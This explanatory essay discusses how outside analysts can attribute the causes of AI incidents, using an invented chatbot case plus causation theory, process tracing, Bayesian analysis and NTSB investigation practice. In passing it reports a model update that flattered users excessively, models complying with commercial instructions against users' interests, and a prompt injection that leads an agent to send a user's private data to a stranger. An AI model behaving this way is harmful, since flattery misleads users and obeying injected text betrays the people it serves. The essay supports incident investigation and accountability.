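# How Outside Analysts Can Attribute the Causes of AI Incidents When Company Incentives Are Hidden

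## What has to be explained after an AI incident, and what outsiders cannot see

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system causes harm, though laws and databases define the term differently. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Attributing an incident means working out why it happened and how much each cause mattered. Journalists, academics, insurers and regulators often try to do this from outside the company that built the system, while the company holds most of the evidence and has a stake in the answer.

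Outsiders mostly argue over three explanations. A technical error is a fault in the model, its training, its software or its infrastructure that produced the harmful behaviour. An evaluation gap means that the fault got through because the company never wrote a test for it, designed the test badly, or ran the test and ignored the result. Commercial pressure means that revenue, a deadline or a rival changed a decision that would otherwise have prevented the incident.

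### An invented incident

Suppose a company releases an update to its chatbot. A week later, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot tells him that a normal dose is fine, but taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Some days later he is in hospital. The previous version warned users against the combination. The company had tested the update for help with weapons, encouragement of self-harm and hate speech, but no test covered medical advice. It had told its business customers to expect the update in late May, but released it two weeks early, just before a competitor's launch.

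The model behind a chatbot is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that no engineer writes by hand. Training sets those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model's output fits its examples better. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model produces answers, people or another program score them, and the adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. An evaluation is a test of how a model behaves, which the developer usually runs before release. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, instead of only replying in text. A transcript is the stored record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, plus its written reasoning if the company keeps it.

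In accident investigation, the proximate cause is the last event or fault in the chain before the harm, here the wrong answer about ibuprofen. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but did not cause it alone.

The international rules for air accident investigation define both "causes" and "contributing factors", but IFALPA, the world federation of airline pilots' associations, wants investigators to stop using the word "causes". Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that the media often read only the paragraph under that heading in a long report, which leaves the public thinking a few easily avoided errors explain the crash. The federation has a stake in this, because such paragraphs often blame pilots. But the worry also applies to AI, where a headline such as "A bug in the update" could be accurate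 while leaving out most of what went wrong.

### How the three explanations fit together

Technical error, an evaluation gap and commercial pressure can all contribute to the same incident, though people often argue as if accepting one explanation meant rejecting the other two. Each explains a different part of what happened. Technical error explains what failed. Perhaps reinforcement learning on users' ratings had taught the model that reassuring answers score well. The evaluation gap explains why nobody caught the failure, since no test covered drug combinations. Commercial pressure explains why the company accepted that gap, probably in order to launch early. A company that announces it has traced the problem to a training fault may be telling the truth about what failed, but that doesn't explain why it released the update in that state.

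One explanation can also be part of another. Commercial pressure can lead an AI to give bad medical advice only by influencing how people build or run the system. For example, a manager might cut a test to meet a deadline, or the company might pick a training method because it keeps users coming back. So finding a technical fault never rules out commercial pressure, and an explanation based on commercial pressure is incomplete unless it also identifies how that pressure led to the incident.

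Industrial accident investigators already treat these things separately. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a standard for investigating incidents at the department's facilities, contains a long tree of coded causes. It has separate codes for designs that did not account for all possible scenarios, testing that failed to verify that the design worked, and supervisors who put the schedule ahead of doing the job well. An investigator can attach several codes to one incident. The department also notes that causal analysis can show why nobody discovered the underlying conditions sooner, which is the evaluation-gap question. It wrote the codes for physical sites and supervised tasks, so they fit a software launch only roughly.

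The hard part is deciding how much each cause mattered. Here are four versions of the ibuprofen case:

- The testers had never thought of drug combinations, and would have spent two more weeks on more questions about weapons. The early launch made no difference.
- The testers had planned a medical test for the final week, and a manager cut it when the launch date moved.
- The testers ran a medical test and reported the failures, and an executive released the update anyway.
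- The model that the testers approved was sound, but an engineer's mistake after release put a faulty version on the servers, where no pre-release test could have caught it.

To the man in hospital these are all the same incident, and to a journalist they probably are too. (The third version would contradict the company's account that it had no medical test, but an outsider may have only the company's word for that.)

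The technical cause of an incident can remain unclear even to people with access to all the records. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause was not obvious to OpenAI itself. The company's best guess was that several training changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

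### Why the answer matters

Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the fault was technical, engineers can retrain the model or go back to the old version. If the tests missed it, the company needs a medical evaluation, and perhaps doctors to design one. If the company cut testing short to meet a deadline, neither fix will last, because it will skip some other test in its next rushed launch. The remedy then is to change who has the authority to delay a launch, or the consequences the company faces for launching too early.

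Wrongly blaming commercial pressure also does harm. If a regulator imposes a waiting period on a company whose testers never thought of drug combinations, the company will spend longer running the wrong tests.

Ezell and colleagues make a similar point about agents. Their example is a prompt injection, in which malicious text on a web page gets an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. Better filtering of what the agent reads would help, as would blocking the websites that carry such text, and different people may be able to do each. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent board that would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and base safety recommendations on them, as investigative boards in transport already do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for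 AI insurance, proposes that insurers push for the same kind of inquiry. Its model is aviation, where investigators almost always look past the broken part to the maintenance schedules, training protocols and communication failures behind it.

### What stays inside the company

In the ibuprofen case, an outsider has the man's transcript (if he saved it), two launch dates, and whatever the company chooses to publish. The test plan, the test results and the decision record would help tell the four versions apart. A decision record is any document that shows who approved a launch, a test plan or a risk, when, and for what stated reason. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies preserve this kind of organisational record alongside the technical logs, including documented safeguards, registers of the risks the company assumed,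 and the pathways for approving decisions and escalating concerns. The paper argues that these records may allow investigators to tell whether governance choices contributed to an incident.

Companies publish some information about their tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be because the team rewrote the indicators and added new companies, but they also found companies withholding facts that they used to publish. The finding about evaluations matters more for attribution than the average score. Developers test their flagship models extensively but often describe the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Companies also sometimes publish documents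 late or not at all. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 was long delayed, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

Promises to disclose are just as uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety policies on, among other things, their commitments to share evaluation results. The grades ran from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest. Google DeepMind, which aimed to inform governments about certain dangerous models but did not commit to publishing results, got 43%. OpenAI got 64%, partly for committing to publish the factors relevant to its decisions about major deployments. That commitment is fairly close to promising a decision record, although OpenAI would still choose what to write in it.

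When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own research, with limited external oversight. Existing incident reporting also relies mostly on public data, Ezell and colleagues note, and public data leaves out an AI agent's written reasoning and browser history, which are often what an investigator most needs.

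Companies can legally withhold some of the information that would explain an incident. Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, and a training method can easily qualify. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises this problem for tools that examine a model's internal workings, since they require extensive access to the model and developers want to protect their secrets and security. Confidentiality agreements can bind the employees and outside testers who know what happened. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. If lawyers run the internal inquiry after an incident, outsiders may be least likely to see the frankest account of the launch decision.

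*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigations by access, from white box, where the investigator can inspect the system's internals, to black box, where only the inputs and outputs are visible. It follows a single incident through the levels and shows that the same events support different conclusions at each one. But even white-box access, which might fully explain the advice about ibuprofen, would not reveal the reason for the early launch.

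Selective disclosure is a company's choice to publish some evidence and withhold the rest. After an incident, the company may release a postmortem, its own written account of what went wrong, why, and what it will change. The postmortem can mislead through what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. A technical fault is probably the least damaging cause to admit, because engineers can fix it and it does not give a plaintiff evidence of a motive.

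A company's silence is weak evidence of guilt. It may hold back transcripts because they contain other people's conversations, or test details because they would help attackers. A company that launched carefully has many of the same reasons to keep quiet as one that launched recklessly. Wan and colleagues suspect that the major developers want to avoid ranking near the bottom of their index but have little incentive to be highly transparent. That could be true of a company that has done nothing wrong.

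### Having an incentive and acting on it

When outside analysts cannot see a company's internal records, they may argue from motive, but general claims about motive cannot establish what happened before a particular launch. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes competitive dynamics as a risk because developers in a race become more likely to release unsafe systems. One anonymous participant expected firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable, and compared them with car and chemical companies. That forecast may well be right, but it is about firms in general.

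Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. According to the paper, earlier behavioural research shows that competitive pressure can encourage riskier choices, but that the effect depends on context. If the effect varies, an investigator can't assume that competitive pressure contributed to a particular incident.

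Some research uses the phrase "commercial pressure" in a different sense. In *The Missing Red Line* (2026), it means commercial instructions that a business gives to a model, which can set the business's aims against users' interests. Across eight models in simulated scenarios, compliance with such instructions was highest in healthcare, although one of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, had no catastrophic failures. These results are useful for judging whether a chatbot could be pushed into giving bad medical advice, but they don't help explain why a company moved a launch date.

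Every AI company wants revenue and nearly every one has rivals, including when launches go well, so the existence of pressure can't show that it changed a particular decision. The U.S. Department of Energy's code for schedule pressure applies when work fell short of accepted standards because supervisors were focused on finishing within a certain time. To apply it, an investigator has to show that this focus caused the shortfall, which neither an early date nor poor testing is enough to establish.

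In the ibuprofen case, an email in which the chief executive hopes to beat the competitor shows only the incentive. A project calendar showing that the medical test was removed on the day the launch date moved is much better evidence, and a message giving the new date as the reason for cutting the test is better still. Even then, analysts need formal tests of causation to show that the medical test would have caught the fault and that the company would have acted on the result.

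The lack of such a message doesn't clear the company, either. Pressure can reduce testing months earlier, when a team stops proposing tests because everyone knows there won't be time to run them, so there is no record of anyone cutting them.

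## How to test causal claims when the evidence is partial

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the supposed cause. In the ibuprofen case, commercial pressure passes this test only if the testers would have run a medical test given more time, the medical test would have caught the bad advice, and the company would then have held the update back. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that the testers would have run the medical test, 70% likely that it would then have caught the advice, and 90% likely that the company would then have waited. The chance of all three is about 50%, even though each step seemed likely.

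If the faulty version is still available, an outsider can check the middle step by asking it about common drug combinations. The other steps depend on what people inside the company would have done.

### When two causes are each enough

The but-for test also has a logical flaw. Suppose a manager cancelled the medical test to save the launch date, and on the same day the only doctor qualified to grade the answers resigned. If only one of these had happened, the medical test still wouldn't have run. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that neither event was a cause, which would help the company's legal defense.

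In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern uses a forest fire to show the same flaw in the but-for test. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither passes the test. If the wood had been so wet that the fire needed both, each would have passed. The test fails only when there are more causes than the effect needs.

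One repair from legal theory is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which Richard Wright developed from a proposal by Hart and Honoré. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without that event. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) formalizes this idea. The manager's decision was enough by itself to stop the test, and removing it from that one-member set leaves nothing, so it counts as a cause, as does the resignation.

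The word "sufficient" causes trouble. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it still seem to be a sufficient set of conditions for Pamela's death, so Claire seems to have caused it, even though David did. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that the set is sufficient without that condition, since Pamela dies either way.

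The same thing can happen in a company. Say the manager cancelled the medical test on Monday and the doctor resigned on Wednesday. The resignation would have stopped the test if the manager had not already cancelled it.

An analyst can test a causal claim with Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation, which is the causation of a particular event rather than a general rule such as "smoking causes cancer." The analyst describes the incident as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others, then changes the suspected cause and works out what follows. In Halpern's 2015 version, the analyst may hold other variables fixed while doing this, but only at the values they had in the incident.

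To apply it here, the analyst adds a variable for "the testers abandon the test because they have no grader". That would have happened only if the doctor resigned and the manager had not already cancelled the test, so in the actual week it was false. If the analyst holds it at false and supposes the manager had not cancelled, the test runs, so the manager's decision was a cause. The resignation was not a cause, because the manager cancelled the test on Monday and it would not have run even if the doctor had stayed, whatever else the analyst holds fixed.

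If both things happened on the same day and neither came first, the 2015 version counts them as a cause only jointly, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions count each as a cause by itself, because they let the analyst imagine that the doctor had stayed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, but notes dozens of papers trying to improve on them and compares twelve formal definitions of its own. Halpern knows of no way to prove that a definition is the right one. Anything that passes the but-for test counts as a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl versions, so an investigator needs these definitions only when there is a backup cause.

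Causes can also differ in how much they mattered. Halpern describes a measure of responsibility that he developed with Hana Chockler. A cause's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on that cause alone. Each voter in an 11–0 election has responsibility 1/6 for the result, because five other votes would have to switch before any single vote mattered. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter has responsibility 1. The manager and the doctor who act on the same day each have responsibility 1/2.

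Unlike responsibility, blame depends on what a person knew or should have known. An executive who approved the launch without knowing that anyone had cancelled the medical test may bear responsibility but little blame, unless asking was part of the job. Halpern concedes that it can be hard to find out what someone knew, since corporations often delete emails to cover it up.

These verdicts all depend on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern points out that if a model of someone's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking was a cause. Likewise, an analyst who models the chatbot incident using only software changes can't find that commercial pressure was a cause, however strong the pressure was. Two people can accept the same definition of a cause and still disagree about whether the launch date belongs in the model. Halpern considers this a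 merit because it shifts the argument to how the world works, where he thinks it belongs.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Definitions of causation assume that the analyst knows what happened. Outsiders mostly don't, so they also need a way to get from scraps of evidence to the most likely story. Political scientists have the same problem when they try to explain a single war or election, and one of their methods is process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. He sorts the evidence into four tests, according to whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient for accepting it, both, or neither. Here is how each might work for the chatbot:

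- A straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient. The company launched two weeks early, just before a competitor. That slightly favours commercial pressure, but the update may simply have been ready.
- A hoop test is necessary but not sufficient. If a manager cut the medical test because the launch date moved, the date must have moved first. A calendar showing the cut a week before anyone discussed a new date would eliminate that hypothesis. A calendar showing the right order only keeps it alive.
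- A smoking-gun test is sufficient but not necessary. A message from the manager saying "drop the medical test or we miss the date" would confirm that the deadline led to the cut. Not finding one weakens the hypothesis only somewhat, because the manager may have said it in a corridor.
- A doubly decisive test is both. Suppose the hypothesis is that an engineer put a faulty version on the servers after the testers had approved a sound one. Investigators put the same drug questions, many times over, to the approved version and to the one on the servers. If only the version on the servers gives the bad advice, the fault entered after approval. If both give it, the hypothesis is dead.

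The example of a doubly decisive test concerns software, where investigators can rerun the model. A similar test for motive is hard to think of because investigators can't repeat the meeting where someone chose the launch date.

Collier calls the four categories a useful heuristic that analysts should not apply rigidly. The same message can be a smoking gun for one claim and much weaker evidence for another. For example, the manager's message shows why the company cut the test, but it does not show that the test would have caught the fault.

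Analysts should write down what each explanation predicts before they look at the evidence. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that their favoured explanation predicted whatever they found.

| Where to look | If technical error contributed | If an evaluation gap contributed | If commercial pressure contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | A fault that engineers can reproduce, and that goes away when they reverse a particular change | A fault that a fairly ordinary test would reveal | Nothing distinctive |
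| Test plans and results | Possibly good tests that the system passed | No test for this kind of question, a badly designed one, or a failed test that nobody acted on | A test that someone planned and then cut, shortened or overruled |
| Calendars | A change to the model or software shortly before the bad behaviour began | The same gap in earlier launches that had no deadline | A gap that opened or widened after the date moved |
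| Decision records | Approvers who had no warning of the fault | Approvers who never asked about this risk | Approvers who knew of the missing or failed test and cited the date, revenue or a rival |
| Evidence against it | The same version, under the same conditions, gives good advice | A sound test that ran, and that the approved version passed | The cut came before the date moved, or the test would have missed the fault anyway |

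The columns overlap because one incident can have all three causes. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive.

### The chatbot incident in numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four categories altogether. They argue that evidence differs in strength, not in kind, and that an analyst should ask directly how probable each piece of evidence is under each explanation. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if an explanation is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then says how far to change one's mind:

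odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

This requires explanations that exclude each other, but technical error, an evaluation gap and commercial pressure can all contribute to the same incident. Fairfield and Charman advise redefining such explanations until they are mutually exclusive. For the chatbot, the simplest way is to take one cause at a time and ask, for example, whether commercial pressure changed a decision that would otherwise have prevented the incident. The two possible answers exclude each other, and a technical fault could be present in either case.

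If we treat the four versions of the ibuprofen case as equally likely and count only the one where a manager cut the medical test, the starting probability is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. This estimate is generous to the company, since the executive who released the update despite failed tests may also have been trying to meet a deadline.

The company now publishes a postmortem that doesn't explain the timing of the launch. Suppose the probability of that omission is 0.95 if commercial pressure mattered and 0.70 if it didn't. Both are high because most companies keep quiet about launch decisions. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. This changes the odds from 1:3 to 1.36:3, so the probability that commercial pressure mattered rises from 25% to about 31%.

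Then a journalist obtains a memo in which a manager tells the team to drop one of the remaining tests to keep the launch date. Suppose such a memo is ten times as likely if pressure mattered as if it didn't. The odds that pressure mattered become 13.6 to 3, or a probability of about 82%.

The figure is only ten times because the memo does not name the test. It might have been a test of the chatbot's Portuguese, or a medical test too crude to catch the fault. In either case, the deadline was real but did not cause the incident. The memo could also be a forgery, or one line from a long argument that the testers eventually won. Fairfield and Charman recommend including the source in the description of the evidence, so the analyst judges how likely this person would be to hand over this document under each explanation. By the same rule, a spokesperson's statement that the date "played no role"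 is weak evidence, because the company would probably say that whether or not it was true.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The silence comes to about 1.3 decibels, below the roughly 3 that people can notice in a sound. The memo comes to 10. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive, which means the evidence is a thousand times more likely under one explanation than under its rival. Even the memo is well below that threshold.

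The 0.70 also combines several different explanations. Fairfield and Charman warn against comparing a hypothesis with its bare negation, here "not commercial pressure", for this reason. In their example, detectives find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. For the chatbot, silence might have a probability of 0.80 if the testers never thought of drug combinations, 0.80 if an executive overruled failed tests for some reason other than the date, and 0.50 if an engineer's slip after release was to blame, since the company would then have wanted to say how carefully it had launched. These average 0.70, but the silence favours pressure over the engineer's slip by a factor of about 1.9, and over either of the other explanations by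 a factor of only about 1.2.

The calculation also assumes that the memo and the silence are independent once you know whether pressure mattered, so that learning about one tells you nothing more about the other. That may well be false. For example, the company's lawyers might delete any discussion of launch dates from a postmortem whenever they know an awkward memo exists. Anyone who has seen the memo should then expect the silence whether or not pressure mattered, so the silence adds no evidence and the final figure is 77% instead of 82%.

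That correction is small, but ignoring dependence can cause a much larger error. Suppose an employee who has read the memo describes it to a second journalist, and an analyst counts this as new evidence that is also ten times more likely under pressure. The probability rises to about 98%, when it should hardly have changed. Fairfield and Charman add that different sources are not necessarily independent, because one may have learned the story from the other.

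The other inputs are guesses too, so it's worth seeing what happens when they change. This table gives the probability of commercial pressure after the silence and the memo, keeping the original figures for the silence:

| Starting probability | After the silence alone | Memo 3 times likelier under pressure | Memo 10 times likelier | Memo 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% | 60% | 82% |
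| 25% | 31% | 58% | 82% | 93% |
| 50% | 58% | 80% | 93% | 98% |

Someone who began at 10% and thinks such memos are common ends at 31%, while someone who began at 50% and finds the memo damning ends at 98%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Writing out the numbers shows where they disagree, so they can argue about how often companies write such memos instead of whether executives are greedy. Fairfield and Charman suggest that analysts can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. They acknowledge that such numbers involve a good deal of arbitrariness, so nobody should read "82%" as a measurement.

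### What silence reveals

According to a well-known economic argument, silence should count for far more than 1.36. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose the launches of ten companies each deserve a different score for care, from 1 to 10. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If they all stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 5.5, so every company with a 6 or better gains by publishing. The silent companies now average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish as well. That leaves an average of 2, so the company with a 3 publishes, followed by the company with a 2. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score.

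If an AI company's postmortem omits the reasons for a launch, the omission is close to an admission that those reasons reflect badly on the company only if the company could have disclosed them safely and at no expense, and proved them true. Outsiders would also have to draw the right conclusion from the silence.

Outsiders often fail to treat a company's silence as a sign of bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Theory predicts that nearly all informed players would reveal what they knew, but they disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. When outsiders are that trusting, companies can benefit from hiding bad news.

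The best performers sometimes withhold information too. A 2018 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog describes two examples. Luca and Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants with the very highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while those rated slightly lower did, to stand out from worse ones. A company with a strong reputation for safety might likewise see no need to explain a launch date.

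Legal risk also gives companies a reason to stay silent, because future plaintiffs may quote a company's explanation of its launch decision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) summarises a study that found higher litigation costs following disclosure after the PSLRA, a 1995 American law on securities lawsuits, and suggests that the law may have discouraged companies from disclosing. The study looked at only one consequence of disclosure, and the wider evidence is mixed, since shareholders can also sue a company for hiding bad news. Still, careful and careless companies share this reason for silence, so it pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. An outsider also can't distinguish a company that is hiding its reasons from one that never wrote any down.

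How much analysts can infer from a company's silence depends on the disclosure rules. Suppose a regulator required companies to state their launch reasons and barred the use of honest statements in lawsuits. If the probability that a company would stay silent when commercial pressure had not mattered then fell from 0.70 to 0.10, the likelihood ratio would rise to 9.5, and silence alone would raise the probability that pressure had mattered from 25% to 76%.

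Even under the original figures, an explanation is much more informative than silence. The probability that a company explains its launch is 0.05 if pressure mattered and 0.30 if it didn't. A postmortem that gives the reasons is therefore six times as likely to come from a company where pressure didn't matter, and it cuts the probability that pressure mattered from 25% to about 5%. This holds only if false explanations are rare or easy to expose. Otherwise, a company under pressure could publish a false explanation and get the same benefit.

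### Hindsight and motive

Unlike the people who planned the launch, analysts looking into an incident know how it ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate, after an event, how well one could have predicted it. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* lists studies that have found this bias in medical diagnosis, jurors' decisions and other areas. In the experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the actual outcome about 61% likely on average under hindsight instructions and about 50% likely under foresight instructions.

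An error of that size could matter a good deal in the chatbot case. After a man has bled, it seems obvious that someone should have tested drug combinations. "Nobody thought of it" then sounds like an excuse, and commercial pressure seems like the natural explanation. Hindsight can therefore lead analysts to blame greed for an ordinary evaluation gap without any new evidence.

Hindsight bias varies between kinds of judgment, though. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their own forecasts as closer to the outcome than they actually were, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it. An analyst who automatically discounts every claim that a harm was foreseeable may therefore overcorrect.

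People also judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a replication of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, in which people rated medical decisions after learning the results. Ratings were 0.77 standard deviations lower after a bad outcome when a patient made the decision, and 1.1 lower when a physician did. Psychologists usually call an effect large from about 0.8. Even participants who agreed that they should ignore the outcome showed the bias.

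That experiment measured judgments of decisions, not of motives, but people can easily go from thinking "this was a terrible decision" to thinking "they must have done it for the money". The severity of the harm is poor evidence for that conclusion. If the man had read the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet and thrown the pills away, the incident would have been only a near miss, but the company would have launched on the same day for the same reasons. His injury is a good reason to investigate the launch, but it should not change anyone's estimate of why the company chose the date.

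Analysts can partly guard against hindsight by having someone judge the launch file without knowing what happened next. If that isn't possible, they can at least try to judge it as if they didn't know. In the hindsight experiment, people who first estimated with hindsight lowered their estimates from about 59% to 49% when they switched to foresight instructions.

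## Accident investigation methods and how they apply to AI

Transport investigators have spent decades explaining accidents in which the company involved holds much of the evidence. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. In 2018 it also investigated a death involving an AI system, after one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian.

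### How an accident board works

An accident board must first preserve the evidence. After a plane crash, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires the operator to keep the wreckage, the flight and maintenance records, and internal memos about the accident until the board releases them. Evidence about an AI incident can be lost even if no one tries to hide it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote about AI agents in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so an investigator who arrived five weeks after an incident might have found nothing.

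The board also needs the power to get evidence that a company doesn't volunteer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), NTSB investigators can enter the accident site, subpoena documents and witnesses, and copy correspondence regardless of its date. They alone decide how and when anyone tests the evidence. The rule about dates would matter a good deal for AI, because emails about why a company launched a system may predate the harm by months.

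The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it borrows expertise from the companies involved, as it describes in *The Party System*. The board names the companies as "parties", and their engineers join groups that collect facts under an NTSB investigator. The engineers promise in the *Certification of Party Representative* to withhold nothing relevant. The rules attached to that form also bar them from publicly giving opinions about the cause before the final report, and keep lawyers and insurers out of the investigation.

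The parties check the factual reports for accuracy and can submit their own view of the cause, which goes into the public file. According to NTSB (2024), the board alone analyses the facts, and its five members vote on the probable cause. A company that reviews its own procedures after an accident must give the board its findings and identify any it considers legally privileged. A similar rule for AI would cover the lawyer-run inquiries that outsiders are least likely to see.

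The NTSB does not assign blame or liability. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can still be used in court. These limits probably make companies and witnesses more candid, but they also give the board less reason to ask whether someone put money ahead of safety.

The final report usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The report states a probable cause, often with contributing factors, and may recommend changes. One weakness of the system is that it relies on engineers whose employers have something to lose. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB's aviation investigations, recommended strengthening the party process and expanding the statement of causation.

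### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It also could not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

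The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It then held off braking for one second without warning the operator, because Uber's engineers were worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By the end of that second, braking could not prevent the crash. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

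The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors in its simulations, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that a standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

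Uber and Volvo were both parties to the investigation, and much of the evidence came from them. Investigators could check some of it because Volvo's control modules had recorded the car's movements separately from Uber's software. They could also check the operator's claim that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, and the tablet's data showed that she had not. But for many AI incidents, the company's logs and whatever the user saved may be the only records.

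The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and not dealing with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as factors that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

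The report's findings include the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian, but that statement of cause does not. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so safety depends on how well the company prepares for them. Under the but-for test, however, the tracking fault, the lack of Volvo's automatic braking and the operator's distraction were probably all causes. Choosing one of them as *the* probable cause was a judgment about what to emphasise, and it made it easy for headline writers to focus on the operator and her phone.

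### Fault trees and HFACS

Investigators can organise the same facts in several ways. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) warns that an accident model influences both the data investigators collect and the factors they identify as causes. She has her own model to promote, but her warning is easy to check by applying different methods to the Uber crash.

A fault tree starts with one precisely defined bad event at the top. The analyst works downwards, asking what could produce it, and joins the answers with AND gates, where every condition is necessary, or OR gates, where any one is enough. A simple tree for the crash has an AND gate at the top:

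crash = pedestrian in the car's path AND Uber's software doesn't brake in time AND Volvo's braking is off AND the operator doesn't react

In a fault tree, the event "Uber's software doesn't brake in time" has an OR gate below it, since either a missed detection or a decision to hold off braking could be enough to cause it. The analyst needs to know how the system works to build the tree, and then uses it to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the event, which are much like the sets in the NESS test.

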